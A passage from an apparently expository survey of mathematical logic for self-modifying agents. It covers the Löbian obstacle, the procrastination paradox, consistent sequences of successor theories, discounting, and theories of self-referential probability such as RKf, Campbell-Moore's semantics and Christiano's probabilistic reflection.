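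The story fits the suggester–verifier model exactly. Pressing the button is the fallback action, with a utility of 1. Waiting is worth whatever the successor's action is worth. The successor's code guarantees that it will either press or have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. If the agent can use line 2 of the earlier argument, waiting is worth at least 1 in both cases, so the verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits. If the agent uses ZFC, line 2 is not available, so the proof fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, so a remedy for the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

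### The procrastination theorem

A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, so agents that share such a theory can be expected to behave badly. But the procrastination paradox also arises when every agent has a different theory and all the theories are consistent.

Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be an endless sequence of theories that include PA, with an algorithm that generates their axioms. Agent n reasons in Uₙ and presses the button unless Uₙ proves that a later agent will. Let Lₙ be the statement that some agent later than n presses. "Agent n presses" then means that Uₙ does not prove Lₙ, so

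Lₙ ↔ for some k > n, Uₖ does not prove Lₖ.

As with Yablo's list, the diagonal lemma gives a single formula L(n) with this property. Suppose that each theory proves the soundness schema for the next one. Then the following argument works in Uₙ for every n.

1. Either Uₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁ or it does not.
2. If it does not, agent n+1 presses, and so Lₙ holds.
3. If it does, then Lₙ₊₁ holds, by the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁.
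4. If Lₙ₊₁ holds, so does Lₙ, because any agent later than n+1 is also later than n.
5. Lₙ, from lines 1 to 4.

So every theory in the sequence proves that a later agent will press, which means that every agent waits and each Lₙ is false. The theories are also ω-inconsistent. For any particular k, a computation can check the proof of Lₖ in Uₖ, so U₀ proves of each later agent individually that it does not press, while also proving that some later agent does.

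McGee's proof about FS also ends with an exception that always lies further along the list, but it starts from different assumptions. McGee used a single theory, and his contradiction depended on the axiom that a generalisation is true if all its instances are. The button argument uses neither a truth predicate nor that axiom. It relies on an infinite sequence of theories, each of which endorses the next. This makes it closer to Visser's hierarchy, where each truth predicate covers only sentences about later ones. Lₙ also resembles Yablo's sentences, with "some later sentence is not provable" in place of "no later sentence is true".

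The consequences are worse than for FS, whose theorems about plain arithmetic are all true. Lₙ is a claim about which proofs exist, and that makes it a sentence of plain arithmetic. The theories are therefore wrong about the ordinary numbers, and the agents act on the mistake.

This can happen only if the sequence is endless. If agent m is the last, Lₘ is false because no later agent exists. A sound theory will not prove Lₘ, so agent m presses.

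### Theories that run out

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory from a series S₀, S₁, S₂, …. S₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before. An agent that uses S₇ can approve a successor that uses S₆, because S₇ contains exactly the axioms that line 2 requires. All these theories are consistent if ZFC plus a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large kind of infinite set) is consistent.

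After seven rewrites the agent is using S₀, and the argument can no longer justify another rewrite. The model counts staying the same as rewriting oneself into a copy, so even an agent that never tries to change would use up its seven steps. In the button story, the first seven agents can each pass the task on, but the one using S₀ has to press the button.

Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the agent runs out of rewrites. An agent whose theory combines S₀, S₁, S₂ and all the other finite levels can choose a successor at level one million, but that successor will have only a million rewrites left. Agents that start at higher transfinite levels also run out, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor also loses some mathematical knowledge, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

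### Two endless sequences

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to keep going indefinitely. It uses the claim that ψ(n) holds for every n, where ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, this claim is true, and PA can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n by computation. But PA cannot prove the general claim, since that would prove the consistency of ZFC.

Let Uₙ be PA with the axioms "if ψ(n), and Uₙ₊₁ proves A, then A", for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma allows each theory's definition to refer to the next theory. Since Uₙ proves ψ(n), it proves the whole soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. Each agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the next theory, and the sequence has no end. All the theories are consistent if ZFC is. But they satisfy the conditions of the procrastination theorem, so each of them proves a falsehood about the button, and the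 agents wait forever. No choice of ψ could avoid this, because the theorem applies to every endless sequence of theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next.

A sound sequence has to give up part of the schema. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein reports a construction developed with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It keeps the condition ψ(n) but replaces the soundness schema with a statement of consistency. Let Vₙ be PA with the single extra axiom

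if ψ(n), then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, Vₙ can verify ψ(n), so it proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. To see that the theories are consistent, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the least number for which ψ(n) is false.

1. The extra axiom of Vₙ is then trivially true, because its condition fails, and PA can prove this by checking n. So Vₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
2. Therefore Vₙ₋₁ amounts to PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. Vₙ₋₂ amounts to PA with the axiom that this theory is consistent, and so on down to V₀.
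3. ZFC proves that all theories of this kind are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then V₀ is consistent.
4. Equivalently, ZFC proves that if V₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

Suppose V₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, and by line 4 it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, V₀ is too. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. If V₁ were inconsistent, V₀ would prove this, but V₀ also proves that V₁ is consistent, so V₀ would be inconsistent.

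Each Vₙ has only one axiom beyond PA, which is that the next theory is consistent if ψ(n) holds. This axiom is true because the next theory is consistent. So Vₙ is sound, meaning that everything it proves about numbers is true.

The successors still lose theorems, because Vₙ proves everything that Vₙ₊₁ does and also proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. But by one common measure of strength, which assigns each theory an ordinal, the loss eventually stops, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein conjectured that every Vₙ has the same ordinal as PA, in which case the agents would lose no strength by this measure.

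### Which goals the sound sequence can handle

An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent can still trust that theory's Π₁ conclusions. These are statements of the form "for every k, P(k)", where a computation can check P(k) for each k. If Vₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ statement, P(k) would fail for some k, and Vₙ₊₁ would also prove that it fails, because a computation can show this. Vₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, but Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. Vₙ can therefore prove the soundness schema for Vₙ₊₁ when A is a Π₁ statement.

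Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal that fits. If a computer could in principle simulate the world, a finite computation can determine whether the world still exists at a given time t. The goal is for the world to exist at every t. If a plan fails, it fails at some definite time, and a simulation up to that time would show the failure.

"The button is eventually pressed" has the form "for some t, the button is pressed at time t". If this is false, no particular moment shows it to be false, because a press could still come later. An agent's theory can therefore be consistent and still prove that the button will be pressed when it never will be, just as the consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves that an endless search will succeed. The procrastination theorem does not apply to the sound sequence, because that sequence does not trust successors about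 such claims, including Lₙ. If the goal has a deadline, as in "the button is pressed by time 100", one can check it, and the agents can trust each other about it.

### Discounting

A suggester–verifier agent compares expected utilities, and these comparisons don't automatically have the right form either. The total utility of an action a may depend on an infinite future, so no finite calculation yields it exactly. Fallenstein and Soares solve this with discounting. They give each time step t a weight γₜ, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The utility at each step, u(a, t), lies between 0 and 1, and the total value of a is the sum of γₜ × u(a, t) over all time steps.

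After N steps, the most that a could still be worth is what it has earned so far plus all the remaining weights. The least that the fallback action could be worth after N′ steps is what it has earned so far. The claim that a is at least as good as the fallback is equivalent to the following:

For every N and N′, the highest value *a* could have after N steps is at least as great as the lowest value the fallback could have after N′ steps.

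If a is at least as good, this always holds. If a is worse, the two totals differ, and once N and N′ are large enough, the estimates are close enough to the totals for the difference to show. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are rational numbers that a computer can calculate, the comparison has the form "for every k, P(k)". An agent that uses Vₙ can then trust a successor that uses Vₙ₊₁ to make the comparison.

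For the button, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let each step from the press onward have utility 1. Never pressing and pressing immediately then compare as follows.

| Steps considered | Most that never pressing could be worth | Least that pressing now could be worth | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | no |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 | no |

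Two steps are enough to refute the claim that never pressing the button is as good as pressing it now. Waiting one step and then pressing is also worse, since it is worth only 1/2 in total, compared with 1 for pressing now. The agent therefore has no proof that it may wait, so it presses.

This solution changes the goal, since the original agent did not care when the button was pressed. If the weights have a finite sum, everything after some distant date matters very little, even in total. A civilisation that flourishes until that date and then dies out is therefore almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Many people would reject that judgement, however distant the date.

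### Does endless postponement matter?

The procrastination theorem needs infinitely many agents, and real agents may never form an infinite sequence. One can therefore regard the paradox as an ordinary mistake about recursion. Each agent's argument refers to the next agent's, with no base case in which an agent presses the button. If the universe is finite, or if the designers build in a countdown that limits how often the agents can defer, the sequence ends and some agent presses the button. On this view, we should not expect any method of reasoning to behave well in infinite decision problems, since many otherwise reasonable methods fail there.

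One reply is that people have no difficulty with this infinite problem. They can see that if all the agents are in the same position and the first one waits, they will all wait, so the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal theory that implies the agent should wait misses this reasoning, and we do not know what else it misses.

The agents' beliefs about the length of the future also matter more than its actual length. Suppose time will end after a thousand steps, but the agents' theories describe an endless future. Their proofs that they may wait are the same as before, and time runs out before anyone presses the button. If they know the end date, the same chain of arguments can still delay the task until the last possible moment, which is risky if anything could go wrong before then. A countdown works, but it again limits the number of rewrites.

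The objection applies to the procrastination paradox, not to the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when an agent wants to build only one successor. Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

### Using a logic without proving it sound

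Mathematicians use their methods without proving them sound, so it can seem unreasonable to demand more of an artificial agent. The agent already acts on its own proofs. It might treat any proof in S the same way, whoever finds it, and assume that S is sound without making that assumption an axiom. Löb's theorem concerns what S can prove, so it does not forbid an agent from relying on S in practice.

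This is correct for proofs that the agent can inspect, because it can check a successor's proof and accept the conclusion. But an agent that builds a successor has to decide before those proofs exist. A suggester–verifier agent acts only if it has proved that the action is good enough, so a background assumption that its proofs don't use cannot help it meet that condition. If we change the condition to use the assumption, we have a different agent, and we have to ask whether it can trust successors that use the new condition.

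Weaver proposes a precise change of this kind. He adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The predicate obeys the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the converse. It also obeys principles for "and", "or" and "every" like those of FS, although sentences containing it follow intuitionistic logic. A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system then proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything it can prove is assertible.

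The new predicate does not lead to the liar paradox. The system refutes "this sentence is not assertible", but it can't conclude from this that the sentence is assertible. It can only prove that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

Suppose the machine now acts whenever it proves that A is assertible. If the assistant has proved A, then A is assertible, and the machine can act without checking the proof. If the machine proves "A or A is provable", then A is assertible in either case. If it proves that every instance A(n) is provable, then every instance is assertible, and the generalisation is assertible by the principle for "every". Weaver also proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions.

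This gives the machine a good reason to rely on an assistant that looks for proofs of A. A successor that follows the machine's own new rule is a different matter. Such a successor acts when the system proves "A is assertible". To approve it by the same standard, the machine would have to prove

if "A is assertible" is provable, then A is assertible.

This is an instance of the soundness schema, applied to the sentence "A is assertible". By Löb's theorem, the system can prove it only if it already proves that A is assertible. The machine can prove instead that it is assertible that A is assertible, which is one repetition more than its rule allows. Letting the rule accept any number of repetitions doesn't help, because the successor may then use any number too, and to approve it the machine would need a fixed number m that covers every case. One such case is a proof with exactly m repetitions,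 and Löb's theorem applies to it as before. The same argument works against any rule that lets an agent act only after its system has proved that some condition holds.

One can also try to avoid Löb's theorem by weakening one of its premises. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who do not always know whether they know something. This gives up the counterpart of P3, on which the proof of Löb's theorem depends. The assumption is plausible for human-like agents with imperfect information, but an agent that acts on formal proofs cannot give up P3, because P3 is a fact about provability that no designer can change. The logic also treats knowledge as an operator. If it used a predicate and the diagonal lemma instead, the knower paradox would return, since the paradox needs only Factivity and Necessitation.

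The remaining option is to stop requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But avoiding the obstacle did not by itself show that such agents would trust their successors, and the probabilistic logic that Christiano and colleagues designed partly for this purpose has its own procrastination paradox.

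## Probability as a predicate: finite and countable additivity

An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs still needs beliefs about its own probabilities, so its language needs a symbol for them. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024; preprint 2022) ask in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* which laws of probability such a symbol can obey. They describe two systems, RKf and RKσ, where the K refers to Andrei Kolmogorov, who axiomatised probability in 1933. Both systems use classical logic and resemble FS. They differ over countable additivity, which determines whether the theory can be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

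### Two sets of axioms

RKf contains a theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, with induction for formulas that contain Pr. Every sentence has a probability from 0 to 1. For all sentences A and B, including those that contain Pr:

- Pr("not A") = 1 − Pr("A").
- Pr("A or B") = Pr("A") + Pr("B") − Pr("A and B"), and "A or B" is at least as probable as each of its parts.
- If A is a sentence of plain mathematics, Pr("A") = 1 if and only if A.
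- Necessitation: from a proof of A, infer Pr("A") = 1.

RKσ adds countable additivity, and uses the real numbers so that it can express the limits this involves.

Kolmogorov required necessary truths to have probability 1. RKf has no symbol for necessity, but anything that follows from the laws of mathematics and probability is necessary, so Necessitation is a reasonable substitute. Factivity is much less plausible for probability than for truth, since it would mean that whatever the agent is certain of (gives probability 1) is the case. The usual argument for it relies on Regularity, the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1. Most philosophers reject Regularity because it seems natural to be certain of simple observations, which are not necessary truths. Since Factivity and Necessitation together lead to the knower paradox, Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation and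 drop Factivity, as FS does. They also drop the converse of Necessitation, which FS keeps, because even a proof that A has probability 1 does not guarantee A.

### McGee's argument with probabilities

A lottery with one ticket for every natural number, each equally likely to win, shows the difference between finite and countable additivity. Each ticket has probability 0 of winning, as does any finite set of tickets, but some ticket is certain to win. Finite additivity allows this lottery, but countable additivity rules it out, because the probability that some ticket wins would then be the sum of infinitely many zeros, which is 0. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, among others, doubted that rational belief must be countably additive.

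In RKσ, countable additivity plays the role that the quantifier axiom plays in FS, and McGee's argument works as before. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose a sentence c₀ that is equivalent to "for some n, I am not certain of cₙ", where c₁ is "I am certain of c₀", c₂ is "I am certain of c₁", and so on.

If the agent is certain of every sentence "I am certain of cₙ", countable additivity makes it certain of "for every n, I am certain of cₙ". The other steps are the same as in FS, with "I am certain of" in place of "is true".

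RKσ therefore proves that the agent is less than certain of at least one item on the list, but also proves, for each item, that the agent is certain of it. This makes RKσ ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent, and its theorems about plain mathematics are true, for the same reasons as in FS. If we add the axiom that every probability is 0 or 1, we can recover FS by reading "true" as "has probability 1". Cieśliński and colleagues use this to argue that FS can be interpreted in RKσ, which would make RKσ at least as strong as FS. Like FS, RKσ recovers the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy.

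RKf has a standard model and proves no mathematics beyond what its background theory proves. We can construct such a model by taking the standard model of FS without the quantifier axiom and giving probability 1 to the sentences that T applies to and 0 to the rest. In this model the agent is certain of c₀ and of every other item on the list. So c₀ is false, and the agent is certain of a falsehood about its own certainty. As in the infinite lottery, each sentence "I am not certain of cₙ" has probability 0, but "for some n, I am not certain of cₙ" has probability 1.

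Cieśliński and colleagues conclude that RKf "can be trusted" as a basis for studying further principles, while RKσ cannot. This is a fair verdict on the theories, but in this model the agent's beliefs are ω-inconsistent instead of the theory. RKf describes the agent correctly, but the agent expects to find an exception that does not exist.

### Introspection

RKf becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that an agent who is certain of A is certain that it is certain of A. One might expect this principle to hold for a rational agent, since such an agent should know its own mind. The proof of inconsistency uses a sentence ρ equivalent to "I am not certain of ρ".

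1. Suppose Pr("ρ") = 1.
2. By the new axiom, the agent is certain that Pr("ρ") = 1.
3. "Pr("ρ") = 1" is equivalent to "not ρ". So the agent is certain of "not ρ", which gives ρ probability 0 and contradicts line 1.
4. Therefore Pr("ρ") is less than 1, and ρ holds.
5. Pr("ρ") = 1, by Necessitation from line 4. This is a contradiction.

Similar arguments rule out two related principles, but the converse of the first is consistent with RKf.

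| Possible axiom | Can we add it to RKf? | What it implies about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| If I am certain of A, I am certain that I am certain of A | no | ρ is provable, but its probability is below 1 |
| If I am certain that I am certain of A, I am certain of A | yes | the probability of ρ is above 0 |
| If I am not certain of A, I am certain that I am not | no | "not ρ" is provable, but ρ has probability 1 |
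| If I am certain that I am not certain of A, I am not certain of A | no | ρ is provable, but its probability is below 1 |

Cieśliński and colleagues show that the second principle is consistent by giving an interpretation in which every sentence has probability 0, 1/2 or 1. An agent's theory can therefore include the principle that the agent is right whenever it is certain that it is certain of something, but not the principle that it is right whenever it is certain that it is uncertain of something.

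These results concern axioms. Line 5 applies Necessitation to a consequence of the new axiom, which is legitimate only if the axiom is part of the theory. The proof therefore does not rule out an agent that is in fact certain of all its certainties, as long as its theory of itself does not include this principle.

The theory also cannot include the general statement "whatever this theory proves has probability 1", even though Necessitation guarantees this for each theorem. The statement implies that if the theory proves 0=1, then 0=1 has probability 1. But the theory proves that 0=1 has probability 0, so it would also prove that it does not prove 0=1. This would be a proof of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory would be inconsistent. Giving up Factivity therefore does not remove this obstacle to self-trust.

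Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether the theory could instead assert that the conditional probability of A, given that A is provable, is 1 whenever it is defined. The same example appears to rule this out. Given any condition with positive probability, 0=1 has probability 0, so "0=1 is provable" would need to have probability 0. Because "0=1 is provable" is a sentence of plain mathematics, RKf would then imply that it is false, and the theory would again have proved its own consistency.

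### Deferring to one's own probabilities

The version of Van Fraassen's principle for later probabilities has familiar counterexamples. If I expect to take a drug tomorrow that will convince me I can fly, my conviction tomorrow is no reason to think that I will be able to fly. Van Fraassen regarded the version for present probabilities as "uncontroversial": given that my probability for A is a, my probability for A should be a. But RKf cannot have this version as an axiom either.

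1. Suppose the agent gives "Pr("ρ") = 1" a probability above 0. By the principle, the probability of ρ given this sentence is 1.
2. The sentence is equivalent to "not ρ", and the probability of ρ given "not ρ" is 0. So the supposition is wrong.
3. "Pr("ρ") = 1" therefore has probability 0, and so does "not ρ". Hence Pr("ρ") = 1.
4. By Necessitation, "Pr("ρ") = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts line 3.

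The version of the principle for later probabilities causes a related problem. An agent that satisfies RKf and the principle cannot be certain that its probabilities will stay the same until tomorrow, even if they will. If it were certain, deferring to tomorrow's probabilities would amount to deferring to today's. This is awkward for an agent that wants to trust an exact copy of itself.

Schechter derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. The principle requires only that the rational credence, or degree of belief, in the conjunction "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" be 0. It would be odd to give any credence to rain while also thinking that rain deserves none. Now let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". The conjunction "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is then equivalent to "L and L", and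 so to L. By the principle, the rational credence in L is 0. L is equivalent to that statement, so we have proved L, and a proved sentence should not have credence 0.

The argument uses simple rules for "and" but does not use proof by contradiction or the law that every sentence or its negation holds, so some of the usual non-classical responses to the liar do not apply. Schechter discusses several other responses, including a hierarchy of credences and the view that L has no rational credence. Rejecting the principle may be the best option, but Schechter thinks this would mean giving up the search for an acceptable principle of this kind. Logical induction instead keeps a softened form of van Fraassen's principle.

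### Probabilities that no program can compute

Countable additivity has another difficulty besides self-reference. Even if the language has no symbol for its own probabilities, a countably additive agent needs to know too much arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to have probabilities that a machine could compute and a language rich enough for science. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* how these demands conflict.

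They start with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. Its language is that of arithmetic with a few empirical symbols, such as one for "the nth swan is white". Every model uses the standard numbers and differs from the others only in the empirical facts. There are three conditions on a probability assignment P:

- A sentence that is true in every such model has probability 1.
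- If no such model makes both A and B true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.
- P is countably additive. Logicians call this the Gaifman condition.

No formula of arithmetic defines an assignment P that meets these conditions. A true sentence of plain arithmetic is true in every model and so has probability 1, while a false one has probability 0. If a formula defined P, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no program can compute P either.

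Mercier and colleagues show that weakening the first condition to require probability 1 only for the theorems of PA does not help as long as the Gaifman condition remains. For example, if PA is consistent, it proves every instance of its own consistency statement, so each instance has probability 1. By countable additivity, the statement itself has probability 1, although PA cannot prove it. Repeating this step for sentences with more quantifiers gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1.

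Gaifman and Snir responded by calling P definable if its values for empirical sentences without quantifiers are definable. These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for having a rich language, because the agent can no longer work out its probabilities for statements of arithmetic.

They then drop the Gaifman condition and replace truth in the standard numbers with provability in PA. A program can compute some assignments of this kind *in the limit*, meaning that its guesses for each sentence approach the right probability, but it never gives a bound on the error. We can construct one such assignment by going through the sentences in order and accepting each one unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

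No program can do better than this. Suppose a program could compute every probability to any desired accuracy. We could then go through the sentences one by one, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the choices made so far always had positive joint probability. This would produce a complete, consistent and computable extension of PA, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Approximating the probabilities only from below would be no easier, because approximating "not A" from below also approximates A from above.

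A computable reasoner therefore cannot give probability 1 to all the theorems of PA while its probabilities obey the law for "or". It must be uncertain of some theorems, at least until it has had time to find their proofs. RKf does not avoid this problem, because in any standard model of RKf the sentences of plain arithmetic with probability 1 are exactly the true ones, so the probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, let alone computable. RKf describes an ideal that no program can reach, although a program can prove theorems about it.

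Mercier and colleagues regard a probability as useless to finite beings if it can be computed only in the limit, because we never know how far the current guess is from the right answer. That seems too harsh if the guesses along the way are good by some other standard, which is the idea behind logical induction.

### Probabilities as ranges

RKf and RKσ are modelled on FS. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) instead extends Kripke's construction to probability. It starts with a set of possible worlds. Each world settles the ordinary facts and has a probability measure over all the worlds, which represents how probable the agent finds them when the agent is in that world.

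In Campbell-Moore's example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue or red, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the blue world and 1/2 to the red one. The first stage of the construction makes "the ball is blue" true in the blue world and false in the others. The second stage makes "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2" true in the blue and red worlds. The third stage makes it true in those two worlds that the agent is certain that this probability is 1/2.

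The rule for "the probability of A is at least r" allows for sentences that do not have a value yet:

- It is true if the worlds where A is true have a total probability of at least r.
- It is false if the worlds where A is false have a total probability of more than 1 − r.
- Otherwise it is undefined.

Suppose three worlds are equally probable and A is true in one, false in another and undefined in the third. Then the probability of A is a range from 1/3 to 2/3. As in Kripke's construction, the process reaches a fixed point, where sentences grounded in ordinary facts have exact probabilities. The ordinary liar sentence λ is undefined in every world, so its probability is the range from 0 to 1. The same is true of "λ or not λ" and "λ and not λ", although standard probability theory gives them probabilities of exactly 1 and 0.

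For the final semantics, Campbell-Moore closes off the gaps, as in the models of KF. Introspection then needs careful wording. In a closed-off model it holds that the probability of λ is not at least 1/2, but only because the matter is undefined. It is not true in the sense of T, and the agent is not certain of it. Campbell-Moore therefore puts the truth predicate into the principle:

If it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, the agent is certain that it is.

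The same holds for "not at least r". Both principles are consistent, and they hold if, in every world, the agent is certain of its own measure. This version is less demanding than the original because the agent need not notice that its probability for the liar sentence is undefined.

If the measures on the worlds are countably additive, both ends of the ranges satisfy the Gaifman condition. The semantics also uses the standard numbers, so it has both properties that RKσ cannot combine. It avoids McGee's argument by not giving every sentence an exact probability. Campbell-Moore also gives axioms that extend KF to probability, but her completeness proof needs a rule with infinitely many premises, which no machine could apply. Cieśliński and colleagues still consider it an open question what a reasonable KF-like theory of subjective probability would be.

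### Probabilities from revision

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) also develops a semantics that is based on the revision theory of truth and keeps classical logic and exact probabilities. In the first version, the probability of a sentence is the fraction of earlier stages at which it was true. If λ alternates between true and false, starting with true at stage 0, its probabilities at stages 1 to 4 are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and they approach 1/2 as the stages continue.

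At stage ω, the probabilities keep any property that held from some earlier stage onward, provided that the property is preserved under limits. "At most 1/2" is preserved but "less than 1/2" is not, because a sequence of numbers below 1/2 can approach 1/2. The same rule applies at later limit stages, where the probabilities are finitely additive and A always has the same probability as "A is true". An agent can therefore treat the two as equally likely, although in classical logic it cannot treat them as equivalent for every A. But the probabilities are not countably additive, because McGee's argument shows that each item on his list has probability 1 at these stages, and so does the statement that some item is not true.

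These probabilities are unsuitable as ordinary beliefs. The facts about a coin are the same at every stage, so "the coin lands heads" has probability 1 or 0, never 1/2. Campbell-Moore therefore gives a second version that uses possible worlds. The probability of A at the next stage is the total probability of the worlds where A is true at the current stage. "The coin lands heads" can now have probability 1/2, but if there is only one world, the probability of λ keeps switching between 0 and 1. A and "A is true" may also have different probabilities at limit stages, unless one adopts a weaker rule for those stages.

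### When a belief affects its own truth

All these theories assume that a rational agent's beliefs should obey the laws of probability as far as possible. Michael Caie questioned this assumption in 2013 with an argument that applies to everyday cases as well as to sentences like ρ. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence. She cannot hide her feelings, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

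One standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is based on accuracy, or how close each credence is to the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. By a common measure, the sum of the squared distances, for any credences that break the laws, some others that obey them are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. But this comparison holds the facts fixed, even though Alice's credence helps to determine them. Caie argues that she should compare how accurate each set of credences would be if she adopted it.

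| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Does she get it? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no | 1/4 |

The third row is the best Alice can do if her two credences add up to 1. The fourth row is better, although her credences there add up to 1.5, so by Caie's standard it is rational for her to be incoherent.

Caie raised similar objections to two other arguments for coherence. One is van Fraassen's argument from calibration, and Mahtani (2014) outlines Caie's criticism of it in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*. An agent is calibrated if its credence in claims of a certain type matches the proportion of them that are true. The other argument is that someone with incoherent credences will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. Alice can lose money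 whether or not she is coherent. Suppose she will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if she gets the promotion, at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is at least 1/2, a bookmaker sells her the bet, and she loses what she paid because she does not get the promotion. If it is below 1/2, the bookmaker buys the bet from her, and she pays out 1 because she does get the promotion. She loses at least 1/2 in either case.

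The diagonal lemma gives a sentence π that is provably equivalent to "the probability of π is below 1/2". An agent that believes the theorems of arithmetic cannot reject this equivalence. So the reply that Andy Egan and Adam Elga gave in 2005, that Alice should not believe that her promotion depends on her credence in this way, does not extend to π.

Campbell-Moore accepts that such cases need an answer but rejects Caie's standard of accuracy. For some sentences, his standard would require an agent to have negative credences, to be wrong about its own credences, or to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences. Its recommendations also depend on how one measures inaccuracy, and they can conflict with those of a similarly modified Dutch book argument. She suggests that the agent should use its current credences to judge how accurate other credences would be. She also thinks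 that an agent should not bet according to its credences in such cases.

The underlying disagreement is about whether forming a belief is like choosing an action. By Caie's standard, Alice does well to adopt a credence because of what it brings about, even if it does not fit the rest of what she believes. In the fourth row, she is certain that she won't get the promotion but still has credence 1/2 that she will. Campbell-Moore's standard avoids this, but it does not always give a stable answer. If Alice knows that her credence is below 1/2, she can infer that she will get the promotion, so she should raise her credence to 1. She can then infer that she won't get it, so she should lower her credence to 0. The liar sentence alternates between true and false in the same way in the revision theory.

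Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about such sentences. Assigning them the whole interval from 0 to 1, as in Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style semantics, would be a natural way to represent this. But an agent that compares expected utilities also needs a rule for using the interval, since the interval alone does not determine whether a bet on the sentence is worth taking.

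## Probabilistic reflection: the logic of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz

An agent with exact probabilities for every sentence cannot always know what those probabilities are. In 2013 Paul Christiano proposed that the agent know each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. He brought the idea to a workshop at MIRI, where he, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that worked (Yudkowsky 2013, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*). This version keeps classical logic and the finite laws of probability, but the agent's beliefs about its own probabilities are ω-inconsistent, and the agent cannot believe that it has the self-knowledge it has.

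### Coherence and outer reflection

Let S be a theory such as PA, and add the symbol Pr to its language. A *complete theory* is a consistent set of sentences that contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. A probability assignment P is *coherent* if it obeys these laws:

- Theorems of S have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
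- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P obeys these laws exactly when we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the complete theories that include S so that P(A) is the weight of the theories that contain A. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how to find the weights by building a complete theory at random. We go through the sentences in order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence A open, we add either A or "not A", choosing A with the probability that P gives it conditional on those choices. The chance that the finished theory contains A is then P(A).

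Coherence alone does not connect Pr with P. A coherent agent could give probability 1 to rain and also be certain that Pr("it is raining") is 0. Outer reflection supplies the connection. For every sentence A, including those that contain Pr, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr("A") < b) = 1.

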